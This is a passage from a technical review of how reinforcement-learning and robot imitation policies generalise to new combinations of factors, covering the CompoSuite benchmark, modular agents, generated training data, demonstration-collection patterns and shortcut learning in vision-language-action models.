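| Joined lists | 92.0 | 88.0 | 57.5 | 54.1 |
| FiLM | 94.4 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 58.6 |
| Attention | 94.9 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 74.3 |

FiLM and attention did almost equally well in training on the first task but very differently in testing. The test rates understate the effect of new pairs because the test also included familiar ones. On the first task, each of two colours could have three effects, one of which formed a new pair with that colour. If all effects were equally likely, five out of nine test episodes contained at least one new pair. If success in the other episodes stayed at the training level, FiLM succeeded in about 51 per cent of episodes with a new pair and attention in about 90 per cent.

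The agent without text succeeded in 86.3 per cent of test episodes on this task, so most episodes could be solved without the descriptions. The red-ball task gives stronger evidence that the text helped, since attention raised test success from 48.8 to 74.3 per cent. When agents learned the same task from demonstrations, the success rate fell from 91.4 per cent in training to 53.7 in testing with FiLM, and from 87.1 to 62.8 with attention.

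Later work has extended this approach to whole games. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025), agents play unseen games using a model that predicts what will happen based on a description of the game's rules. Unlike some earlier systems, this one doesn't need expert demonstrations or a slow search through possible moves at test time.

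### Later tests of new colours, objects and worlds

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) provides a further test in a simulated playroom, but its agents learned by imitating people, with an additional reward from a network that scored how human their behaviour looked. The researchers removed all 23,000 or so episodes containing an orange duck and kept those with other orange objects or ducks of other colours. An agent trained on the remaining episodes lifted orange ducks and named their colour almost as well as one trained on all the data. The test covered only one combination, although the researchers chose it at random.

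In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) withheld six of the 18 combinations of colour and object, such as red boxes, from training in several grid-world tasks. In some other tasks, they withheld whole instructions. Averaged over six tasks, an agent that simply joined text and image succeeded in 74 per cent of test episodes, compared with 76 per cent for an agent with attention. But the first agent's success rate ranged from 28 to 100 per cent depending on the task.

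The researchers' own network selected a small processing module for each cell and used its memory of the instruction and past observations to guide its attention. It averaged 97 per cent, with almost equal returns in training and testing. FiLM averaged only 9 per cent. On some tasks it learned the training instructions but failed on the new ones, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments, while on others it barely learned even the training instructions. Each average comes from only two training runs per task, enough to show the large differences but not to rank methods with similar scores.

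Recent agents handle much richer surroundings. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions and completes complex tasks in unseen three-dimensional worlds, including photorealistic ones created by another AI model. Because new worlds change many factors at once, success in them does not show which combinations an agent can handle. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists goals that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways as an open challenge. Robot arms trained on demonstrations often fail at such goals. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) found this for new pairs of object and place, and *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) found it for a new two-step instruction.

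## CompoSuite: 256 robot tasks built from four factors

Hill and colleagues' agent always had the same body, and the movements for lifting hardly depended on the object. Both conditions make recombination easier. *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) removes both conditions in a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Each task combines one of four arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four objectives, which gives 256 tasks.

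| Factor | Values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 (all commercial models) | Size, arrangement of the joints, limits on position and torque |
| Object | Box, hollow box, dumbbell, plate | Where and at what angle the gripper can take hold |
| Obstacle | None, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall between the bins | Which path is free |
| Objective | Pick and place in a bin, push to a bin, drop in a trash can, place on a shelf | Which steps the robot must carry out |

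Mendez and colleagues chose the factor values so that a policy for one task would be very unlikely to succeed at another. For example, the gripper can grasp the box from above, but the hollow box is too wide for that, so the gripper has to hold it by one edge.

The policy observes the arm's joint angles and velocities and the positions of the object, obstacle and goal, but not the object's shape or which space the obstacle blocks. For example, the wall and the doorway before the object have the same position but block opposite regions. The policy therefore needs the task descriptor, a list of 16 numbers with one entry per factor value. The entries for the task's four values are 1 and the rest are 0. At each step the policy outputs target angles for seven joints and a command to open or close the gripper. The reward rises in stages as the robot reaches, grasps and moves the object, up to 1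 per step once it has completed the task.

### One shared network or sixteen modules

Mendez and colleagues compared two agents that learn many tasks together. The multi-task agent is plain task conditioning: a single network with two hidden layers of 256 units receives the observation and the descriptor. The modular agent consists of 16 small networks, one for each factor value. The descriptor selects four of them, and the program connects them in a chain:

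x₁ = f_obstacle(o_obstacle)

x₂ = f_object(o_object, x₁)

x₃ = f_objective(o_goal, x₂)

action = f_arm(o_arm, x₃)

Each o is the part of the observation that concerns one factor, and each x is a list of numbers that one module passes to the next. To push a plate past a wall with the Panda arm for the first time, the agent connects the plate, wall, push and Panda modules it trained on other tasks.

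The two agents had roughly equal numbers of parameters and trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps per task. The comparison still favours the modular agent in one respect, because its design specifies which observations belong to which factor. The table gives zero-shot success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Multi-task agent | Modular agent |
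|---|---|---|---|
| 56 random tasks | The other 200 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 224 random tasks | The other 32 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| One pick-and-place task and 55 with other objectives | The other 63 pick-and-place tasks | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An additive rule for the four factors has only 13 free parameters, so 56 tasks are more than enough to determine it. The weak results in the first row must therefore arise either because the factors interact or because the networks did not learn the rule.

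Going from 56 to 224 training tasks also makes the test much easier. Each task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in only one factor. On average, a held-out task has 2.6 neighbours in the training set with 56 random training tasks, and 10.5 with 224. The chance that at least one training task shares any given three of a held-out task's four values is about 53 per cent with 56 tasks and 99.8 per cent with 224. The modular agent's 0.88 therefore shows that it can fill isolated gaps in a nearly complete set of tasks.

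### How far did the agents get in training?

Agents trained on a single task reached a success rate of only about 0.4 after 10 million steps. With 56 training tasks, the multi-task and modular agents did only slightly better on the tasks they had practised. Their zero-shot rates of 0.18 and 0.08 should therefore be compared with a little over 0.4 rather than 1, but the drop is still large, especially for the modular agent.

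With 224 training tasks, the modular agent learned much faster and reached about twice the single-task agents' success rate. The multi-task agent's training performance did not improve with the larger set. Both agents succeeded about as often on held-out tasks as in training, so the difference between their held-out success rates (0.88 for the modular agent and 0.41 for the multi-task agent) mainly reflects how well they had learned the training tasks. The multi-task agent may have done worse because it learned too little in training, not because it was unable to recombine what it had learned.

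Mendez and colleagues checked whether some tasks were impossible. In 255 of the 256 tasks, at least one of their trained agents had some success. This rules out impossible tasks as the main cause of failure, but the 255 could include tasks in which even the best agent succeeded only occasionally.

### Why modules need many tasks

Each module trains only on tasks that contain its factor value, an average of 14 tasks when the training set has 56, and 56 when it has 224. The Jaco module, for instance, receives a list of numbers that depends on the object, obstacle and objective, which together have 64 possible settings. After training on 14 of them, the module may work poorly on the numbers that a new setting produces. In the multi-task agent, every training task can adjust all the shared weights, so each weight is trained on more varied experience. In a smaller experiment with 32 training tasks,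 the modular agent generalised poorly, and Mendez and colleagues say the likely reason is the small number of tasks per module.

Sharing weights has a drawback when there are many tasks. Mendez and colleagues suggest that the multi-task agent used separate parts of its network for different tasks, rather than sharing knowledge appropriately, until it ran out of capacity. Interference could add to this problem, because a training step that improves one task also changes weights that other tasks depend on. For example, the same joint angles can require different commands on a Jaco and a Panda, so learning to control one arm can disturb control of the other. In the modular agent, training on the Jaco leaves the Panda module unchanged, though it still changes the object, obstacle and objective modules that both arms use.

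The capacity explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate it. Training larger multi-task networks on the same 224 tasks would test it directly. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks generalised better as both the network and the number of tasks grew, which suggests that a larger network might have narrowed the difference.

### The arm is the hardest factor

Mendez and colleagues also kept one factor value fixed, which left 64 tasks, and trained the agents on 32 of them. The table shows zero-shot success on the other 32.

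| Fixed value | Multi-task agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Pick and place | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| No obstacle | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Hollow box | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All four settings have the same number of tasks and the same share of them in training. The multi-task agent did much better when the arm was fixed than when it controlled all four arms, which is good evidence that arms are the hardest factor for it to generalise across. The modular agent did best with the objective fixed. This does not fit the idea that modular agents always do worse when there are few tasks, but with only three training runs and standard errors of 0.08 to 0.09, the 0.40 and 0.22 in that row may differ by chance.

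In the experiment with a single pick-and-place training task, success also seemed to depend mainly on the arm. The multi-task agent's success rate was 0.30 on test tasks with the same arm as that task and 0.03 on those with other arms. The object and the obstacle mattered much less. For each, the rate was 0.14 when it matched the training task and 0.08 when it did not. Of the 63 test tasks, 48 used an arm that had never performed pick-and-place in training. If the joint movements for this objective depend on the arm, training on one arm does not determine the pair terms needed for the others.

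The modular agent had another problem, because its pick-and-place module had only ever been connected to one arm module. Its output could take any form that worked with that arm module, and nothing in training made it work with the other three. Results were no better when Mendez and colleagues restricted other values to a single training task. With one IIWA task, both agents scored 0.00. With one hollow-box task, the multi-task agent scored 0.09 and the modular agent 0.01, and with one task that had a wall before the object, they scored 0.03 and 0.01. The researchers had mostly chosen values that were relatively easy for single-task agents, so the difficulty of the test tasks is unlikely to explain these failures.

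### Did the agents recombine what they had learned?

An agent could succeed at a new task by repeating what it does in a similar training task. To test this, Mendez and colleagues took each held-out task on which an agent had some success and found which policy worked best on it, among those for training tasks that differed from it in one factor. They then measured how well this policy's success rate on that task predicted the agent's own zero-shot success. The R² was 0.19 for the multi-task agent and 0.03 for the modular agent. The researchers conclude that the multi-task agent was unlikely to be reusing policies from other tasks and had instead exploited the way the tasks are composed.

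The low R² values are evidence against simple copying, but they do not rule out a mixture of several neighbouring policies. R² could also be low if an agent succeeded nearly every time on most of the test tasks, because there would be little variation to predict.

In another test, the researchers gave agents trained on 224 tasks a descriptor with one wrong value, such as "plate" when the object was a box, and the agents performed poorly. This confirms that the agents used the descriptor and that the tasks require different behaviour, so one general-purpose policy could not have produced the zero-shot results. The test does not show how the agents combined the four values, because an agent that had memorised a separate policy for each descriptor would also fail when given the wrong one.

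### Other ways to separate the factors

Using one module per factor value predates CompoSuite. In *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2017) split a policy into a goal module and a robot module, and connected existing modules to control unseen pairs of robot and goal. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out two limits of this design. It needs 30 modules for 20 goals and 10 robots, which they consider a lot to train (although a separate policy for every pair would mean training 200). It also assumes that a single observation shows how tasks differ, which is not true of hidden properties such as an object's weight.

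Wu and colleagues therefore kept one policy and separated the representation of the task. Their tasks varied in two factors, the goal and the physics, where each value of "physics" is a set of parameters such as mass, damping and friction. During training, one encoder per factor looks at recorded steps from a task and produces a short list of numbers. The policy receives both lists:

z = [z_goal, z_physics], with the action drawn from π(a | s, z).

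A penalty keeps the lists for each factor value close to a running average over all training tasks that share that value. For a new pair of values, the program joins their stored averages, so the policy can act without exploring first.

They trained on half of all pairs in three simulated problems: a running robot with 400 pairs, a four-legged robot with 225, and an arm inserting a peg into a tilted hole with 80. The recombined representations led to higher returns than a single policy trained by a form of domain randomisation, and than agents that had first collected eight episodes on the test task. In the running problem, returns fell when each factor value appeared in only two or four training tasks on average, but they stayed well above those of an agent with no information about the task. None of the comparison methods was a plain policy with the goal and physics labels as input, so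 the experiment does not show that separate encoders are better than ordinary task conditioning.

Wu and colleagues also tried the peg task on a real robot. After training in simulation, the robot practised with one direction of tilt, from which the encoder inferred the real-world physics. The policy combined this with the stored goal representations and succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials on the other three directions. The method assumes that the factors are independent, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation.

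Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, considered tasks in which a robot has to deal with several cubes or switches, each with its own goal. The order in which a program lists the cubes never affects the right action, so this is a case where invariance is safe. An ordinary network that receives one long list has to learn this from data. One of their alternatives builds it in:

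action = ρ(Σᵢ φ(u, eᵢ, gᵢ)).

Here u is the state of the robot, eᵢ the state of object i and gᵢ its goal. The same network φ processes every object, and ρ turns the sum into an action. Changing the order of the objects does not change the sum, and the formula accepts more objects than the policy saw in training. Another version uses attention so that each object's representation can depend on the others, which matters when, for instance, one cube blocks another.

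The ordinary network failed to learn to rearrange even three cubes by reinforcement learning. The version with attention learned this and then rearranged up to six without further training. Zhou and colleagues also trained policies on pushing two cubes and on flipping two switches, then tested them on doing both in one episode. They report success rates on new tasks more than 15 times those of ordinary networks, though the ratio is large partly because the ordinary networks' success rates were close to zero. Unlike CompoSuite's modules, φ learns from every object in every task, so adding objects does not divide the training data. Sharing φ works for cubes that obey the same rules, but Jaco and Panda arms respond differently to the same joint commands.

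### Learning from recorded data

Reinforcement learning on CompoSuite mixes two difficulties, discovering how to do each training task and recombining what the agent has learned. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) provides data that can reduce the first difficulty, with a million steps recorded for each of the 256 tasks at several levels of skill. The expert dataset comes from an agent trained to succeed 90 per cent of the time on every task, and the medium dataset from one trained to 30 per cent. The "warmstart" dataset records the early training of separate agents, which succeeded in only about 1 per cent of episodes. A fourth dataset samples an agent's experience as it trained towards 30 per cent success.

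The researchers compared imitating the recorded actions with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards but cannot try out its own actions. They tested each method with a plain network and with CompoSuite's modular design. The table gives success rates on training tasks before the slash and on held-out tasks after it.

| Training data | Plain imitation | Modular imitation | Plain offline RL | Modular offline RL |
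|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 tasks, expert | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| 224 tasks, medium | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| 76 tasks expert, 148 warmstart | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.30 / 0.18 |
| 56 tasks expert, one with the IIWA arm | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.11 | 0.70 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.18 |
| 56 tasks expert, one with pick-and-place | 0.88 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.07 | 0.93 / 0.16 |

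A plain network trained on expert data for 224 tasks succeeded on 73 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 41 per cent for the multi-task agent, which learned by trial and error. This supports the view that the multi-task agent's main difficulty, when given many tasks, was learning the training tasks. But the expert data may also have made recombination easier. It all came from a single modular agent trained on all 256 tasks, so the movements may follow a common pattern that another network can learn.

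Low training success cannot explain the failures in the last two rows, because the policies mastered most of their 56 training tasks and still failed on nearly all tasks with the restricted value. The modular policies did somewhat better than the plain ones here, whereas the modular agent did worse in the original experiments with a single pick-and-place task. Learning from scratch with few tasks may therefore hurt modules more than a shared network. The rates come from three runs with one attempt per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

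The mixed dataset in the third row also tests recombination. Each factor value appears in 19 of its 76 expert tasks, so a learner that could separate the factors should be able to use the expert data to improve on the poorly demonstrated tasks. Modular imitation succeeded on 35 per cent of all training tasks, almost exactly the 34 per cent that had expert data. We would expect this from a policy that learned the well-demonstrated tasks and little else, although Hussing and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. They suggest that the plain networks learned something like an average policy.

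*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) used the same recordings, and data from five other collections of games and robot tasks, to compare types of network. It excluded from training all 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall before the object. This split is stricter than a random one because the policy never sees that pair of values during training.

### Generating data for missing combinations

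In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) used the recordings to create training data for tasks that had none. Their main experiment used only the IIWA arm, which left 64 tasks, and expert data for 14 of them. Fourteen tasks can be enough to determine an additive rule for the remaining three factors, but are too few to determine a rule with unrestricted pairwise interactions.

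Their generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Each example is one step of an episode, with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The generator has a separate encoder and decoder for each factor value, like CompoSuite's modules, but no fixed chain connects them. Attention layers learn from the data how much each part should depend on the others. The procedure repeats the following steps:

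1. Train the generator on all the data collected so far, at first only the recordings of the 14 tasks.
2. Generate about a million steps for each target task not yet solved.
3. Train a separate policy for each of these tasks on the generated steps, using offline reinforcement learning.
4. Run each policy in the simulator. If its success rate exceeds a threshold, initially 80 per cent, add the generated data for that task to the training set. If progress stalls, lower the threshold.

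After four rounds, the average success rate on 32 test tasks rose from about 33 to 55 per cent, and the policies solved nearly all of these tasks at least once. A generator without separate parts for the factors started lower and improved by 17 points rather than 22. A generator with a separate part for each factor, such as arm or object, but not for each value of a factor, improved by 16 points.

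These results are not zero-shot in the usual sense, because step 4 uses attempts at the test tasks to decide which data to keep. Pham and colleagues also report the best policy found for each task, and choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate success. For example, a policy with a true success rate of 50 per cent would on average score 74 per cent in the best of ten evaluations with ten attempts each. However, the average score, which involves no selection across rounds, also rose from round to round, so selection alone does not explain the improvement.

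The attempts take few simulator steps compared with learning a task from scratch. Pham and colleagues count 20,000 steps per task over four rounds. A reinforcement learning method given the same 14 recordings and 100,000 steps of practice on each test task had almost no success. However, the count of 20,000 covers one evaluation per task in each round. The researchers also describe evaluating each policy ten times during training, which would take ten times as many steps.

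Before generating any data, Pham and colleagues also trained ordinary multi-task policies on the 14 tasks. A policy with learned connections between its parts succeeded on test tasks nearly twice as often as one with CompoSuite's fixed chain from obstacle to arm. In the generator, every other component's attention was strongest to the arm, followed by the goal, the object and the obstacle. The fixed chain puts the arm last, so its other modules receive no direct information about the arm's state. Some of the modular agent's failures with few tasks may therefore come from this chain rather than from modularity in general. Pham and colleagues add that generating data and choosing actions may need different connections.

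Even poor generated data helped further training. Pham and colleagues took two tasks on which policies trained on the generated data succeeded only 8 and 12 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning that started from these data reached success rates of 80 to 100 per cent within 500,000 steps, while an agent without them had not succeeded once after 5 million. In a larger experiment with all four arms and recordings of 56 of the 256 tasks, the generator with separate parts again did better than the one without, by a slightly smaller margin.

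## Robot arms trained from demonstrations: new surroundings and new object-place pairings

The policies in this section learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They train without rewards or trial and error, so training does not reveal the failures caused by relying on the wrong cue. If two cues predict the recorded actions equally well, a policy can fit the data using either one.

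Experimenters can closely control which situations demonstrations cover, and two experiments that did so had opposite results. In one, a robot arm put forks into containers in 31 of 40 trials in kitchens that were not in its training data. In the other, a simulated arm always failed to pick up a familiar object from a familiar part of the table if the object had never been in that part during training.

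### Patterns for collecting demonstrations

Changing a table's height or surface between demonstrations takes time. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for ways to prepare a policy for many conditions with few changes to the scene. They measured effort by how many times someone has to change a factor's value. The table shows their main data-collection patterns for two factors with ten values each.

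| Pattern | How the factors change between demonstrations | Different pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Both at once, with each value in only one pair | 10 |
| L | One at a time, always starting from the same base pair | 19 |
| Stair | In turn, each change starting from the latest pair | 19 |
| Complete | Through every pair | 100 |

The first three patterns need about 20 changes to include every value, while Complete needs 100. L corresponds to the full row and column in the earlier four-by-four grid, and Stair corresponds to the linked diagonal. Either would therefore be enough to determine an additive rule, but Diagonal would not.

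In simulation, Gao and colleagues used a program to demonstrate two tasks, placing an object and opening a door. They varied the object's position, the textures of the object and the table, the camera position and the distracting objects. In experiments with two factors, Diagonal, L and Stair generally did better than random pairs that took the same number of changes. After 20 changes, they often did nearly as well as Complete. With all five factors, which gave 100,000 combinations, success was lower and only Stair clearly beat random sampling.

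Diagonal's success is surprising because its data would let a policy infer the object's position from the table's texture. But the simulator shifted the object slightly in each placing episode, so texture did not predict its exact position. The policy also had only one task, and most of the factors did not change where the gripper had to go.

The real robot had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture each had four values. L and Stair each covered these values with 16 combinations, which is also the number of free parameters in an additive rule, and used ten demonstrations of each combination. The researchers trained some policies on these 160 demonstrations alone and others on BridgeData V2 as well, a collection of varied robot demonstrations.

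They first tested L on combinations in which two factors differed from their base values, using nine combinations for each of the ten pairs of factors. Then they moved the robot to two other kitchens.

| Demonstrations | Prior robot data | Successes on new pairs in the training kitchen | Successes in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | Yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |
| L | No | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
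| L | Yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| Stair | No | – | 0 of 40 |
| Stair | Yes | – | 31 of 40 |

Neither varied demonstrations nor prior data were enough alone. The prior data helped most when the researchers kept mixing them with the new demonstrations. With Stair, success in the new kitchens fell from 31 to 21 of 40 trials when they used the prior data only for pretraining. The new kitchens also had unfamiliar countertops, lighting and surrounding objects, so these trials tested new factor values as well as new combinations.

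Varied demonstrations could make a policy less robust to a factor they held fixed. When the researchers added distracting objects in the training kitchen, policies trained only on L or Stair data each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials, while a policy trained without variation or prior data succeeded in 14 of 15. Gao and colleagues suggest that the varied sets may have introduced accidental correlations. With prior data, every policy succeeded in all 15 trials.

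### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Unlike Gao and colleagues' robot, the arm in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* had to choose which object to pick up. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders placed five objects on a simulated table, including an apple, a mug and a Rubik's cube, and instructed the arm to grasp one of them. Reinforcement learning agents that knew the objects' exact positions produced the demonstrations.

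The policies that imitated the demonstrations were vision-language-action models. These start from a network pretrained on images and text, and learn to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters and π0.5 has 3.6 billion.

In the main test of recombination, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training, and the researchers held out its pairings with the other two. The table shows SmolVLA's results as percentages, with 100 episodes per row. "Reached" means the gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the named object.

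| Object and region | Grasped the named object | Reached the named object | Grasped anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen together | 44 | 100 | 57 |
| Held-out pairing | 0 | 2 | 31 |

Missing coverage does not explain this failure if an additive rule applies. Each object was paired with three of the five regions, so any two objects shared at least one region and the 15 training pairs formed a connected graph. The policy also used the same kind of grasping movement for every object.

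The 2 per cent reach rate is well below the roughly 20 per cent expected of an arm that went to one of the five regions at random. The policy had probably learned to look for each object only in the three regions where it had appeared during training. This is more than a fixed link between a name and a place, since the policy needed the images to choose among the three regions. But it amounts to a separate rule for each pair of object and region, and training provided none for the held-out pairs.

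### Why random positions did not teach the policy to follow instructions

Emukpere and colleagues also trained policies with increasingly random object positions. At first each object had its own region. They then enlarged these regions, and at the last level any object could be anywhere on the table. The figures are again percentages.

| Policy | Possible positions of each object | Grasped the named object | Reached the named object | Grasped anything |
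|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Its own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 100 | 98 |
| SmolVLA | Its own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 93 | 48 |
| SmolVLA | Its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 100 | 50 |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere, 35 × 50 cm | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| π0.5 | Its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 60 | 11 |
| π0.5 | Anywhere, 35 × 50 cm | 6 | 16 | 15 |

With the smallest regions, a policy could reach the named object without looking at it, because a gripper that always moved to the centre of the object's region would end within 5 centimetres of the object. With the two larger sizes, the same movement would succeed in at most about 80 and 55 per cent of episodes respectively, if the positions were spread evenly. SmolVLA did better, so it must have used the images to adjust its movements within the region. Its main problem at these levels was grasping the object, not choosing it.

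When objects could be anywhere, their names no longer predicted their positions, so the shortcut stopped working. SmolVLA then reached the named object in only 4 per cent of episodes. A circle with a radius of 5 centimetres covers about 4.5 per cent of the table, so an arm that moved to a random point would do about as well. In most failures, Emukpere and colleagues saw the arm move smoothly and without hesitation towards apparently arbitrary places.

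Randomisation removed a misleading cue but did not make the remaining task easy to learn. In the corridor example, the agent could use the goal directly once wall colour stopped predicting it. Here the policy had to match a name to part of an image, locate that part in space and move there. A network that has not learned to do this can still imitate the general shape and spread of the demonstrated movements.

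When the number of demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 100,000, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent, while π0.5's rose from 4 to 6 per cent. The default training run used only 3.84 million examples, less than one pass through the larger set's 5 million time steps, so the comparison does not rule out that longer training would help.

SmolVLA also struggled when it did not have to choose between objects. With a single object anywhere on the table, it reached the object in 38 per cent of episodes and grasped it in 15 per cent. This is much better than with five objects but still poor.

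### Factors to ignore and factors that must steer

The results may be opposite because a policy can ignore table texture, like the corridor's wall colour, but must follow the name in an instruction, like the goal. The same property can be irrelevant in one task and necessary in another. Xiao and colleagues left colour out of their object factors because it had little effect on success, but a policy must use colour when the instruction is to pick up the red cube.

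Gao and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They report that their policies generally recombined factors best when at least one was visual, meaning that the policy should mostly ignore it. But the policies succeeded in 23 of 36 trials on pairs that included table texture, about the same rate as on the other pairs (36 of 54). The forks needed similar movements, so fork type can also be treated as visual. The pattern then appears, with success in 47 of 63 trials on pairs that included texture or fork type and 12 of 27 on pairs of the remaining physical factors. The hardest pair was fork position and table height, with 2 successes in 9 trials, probably because both change the grasping movement.

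The researchers also treated the task itself as a factor by adding demonstrations of taking the fork out of the container. The policy showed little ability to combine this new task with the conditions they had varied for putting the fork in. This fits the distinction, but the lack of variation in the new task's demonstrations may also explain the failure.

The distinction cannot be the whole explanation. The arm's movement must also depend on the fork's position, yet new combinations of position and fork type succeeded in 8 of 9 trials. The robot could see the position directly and needed no instruction about which fork to use. In Emukpere and colleagues' task, the instruction determined which part of the image mattered, so the two inputs interacted. Agents can learn such interactions. Hill and colleagues' agent recombined verbs and objects in a simulated room where objects appeared at random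 positions, but it learned from rewards and its control task was simpler.

Pretraining alone does not explain the difference between the two studies, because Emukpere and colleagues also started from pretrained robot policies. But the comparison is only rough, because the studies used different robots, networks and amounts of data.

### How instructions lead to the wrong place

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to large datasets assembled from smaller ones that each contain little variety but differ greatly from one another. A policy trained on such data can often infer the task from the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that often grasped the upper of two objects whatever the instruction. It succeeded every time it was told to grasp the upper object but failed when told to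 grasp the lower one.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished two such shortcuts in six policies trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. When they swapped the positions of the named object and another object, five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

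The researchers then kept a familiar scene but changed the instruction to name a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA relied on the scene and still went to the place that matched its original task. The other three models, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training, so they used the instruction to recall a place instead of finding the object.

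In π0.5, the instruction can affect the action directly or by changing how the network processes the image, which helps the network locate the named object. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route separately and counted how often the policy reached moved objects, excluding cases that another shortcut could explain. By this count, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64.

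The policy could therefore locate some moved objects, but the direct route often overrode that information. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so training did little to favour the one that would still work after the object moved.

The pretrained network also affects which shortcuts a policy learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. SmolVLA did not use the viewpoint to choose the task. A version built on a different pretrained network, PaliGemma, relied on viewpoint the most, although it learned from the same demonstrations. However, SmolVLA did follow the scene in the LIBERO tests, so a policy that ignores one visual cue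 may still rely on another.

### Choosing demonstrations to offset a bias

An instruction such as "grasp the small red cube" contains several factors, and a policy may rely on some of them more than others. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, measured this bias in six policies. For each pair of factors, they trained on demonstrations in which the values always matched, then tested them in conflict. For example, after training with blue stars and red cups, the instruction was to grasp a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. They calculated

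D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of episodes in which the policy followed the first and second factor.

For π0.5, D was 0.57 for colour against object type, meaning that the policy followed colour in about 79 per cent of the episodes in which it followed either factor. The other five policies also favoured colour over object type, size and position. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents similarly preferred colour to shape.

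The full ranking is less certain. Colour's lead over the verb was only 1 to 7 points in five policies, while the standard error is about 5 points even if all 400 test episodes count. The researchers also classified videos of the episodes with an AI model, whose labels matched people's in 89 per cent of a sample. No object in the scene matched the impossible instructions, so these tests measured the policies' preferences rather than their mistakes.

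Qi and colleagues then used the ranking to choose demonstrations. For two factors, they collected the diagonal of the grid, a neighbouring diagonal and one column in which the neglected factor stayed fixed while the dominant one varied. The column weakened the correlation between the two factors. They compared this pattern with L and random sampling on three real-robot tasks, such as moving a bun of a given colour from a given place. Each task had 16 instructions, and all patterns used the same number of demonstrations and factor changes.

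When results from the four experiments were pooled, robot arms trained with the new pattern succeeded in 62 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent for random sampling and 33 per cent for L. In the bun task, the new pattern gave better results with 100 demonstrations than the others did with 200. The tests included instructions from training, so the figures do not measure performance on held-out combinations alone. They also do not show how much of the gain came from the column chosen to offset the bias and how much from the diagonals.

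L did poorly here but well in Gao and colleagues' simulations, possibly because every combination in L contains at least one base value, so a policy can often choose correctly from the one unusual word. This would matter more when the action depends on both factors. Qi and colleagues' pattern was not always best. For verb and size in simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 51 per cent of trials with that pattern and 68 per cent with random sampling.

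Xiao and colleagues extended their step-by-step collection to more factors. Once they had a small training set that worked across the grid of textures and shapes, they used it to explore positions and orientations, and then lighting and surfaces. For picking and placing, the three sets of factors had 16, 24 and 9 combinations, which multiply to 3,456. They report a gain of more than 45 per cent over collection without this strategy, using a fifth to a tenth as many demonstrations.

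The procedure requires repeated real-robot tests to find the weak combinations. Covering a combination once may not be enough, since the first policy failed on irregular, light-absorbing objects that were already in its training set. Because the factors describe objects and surroundings, the results are better evidence about robustness than about choosing between named objects.

### Training on instructions that nobody demonstrated

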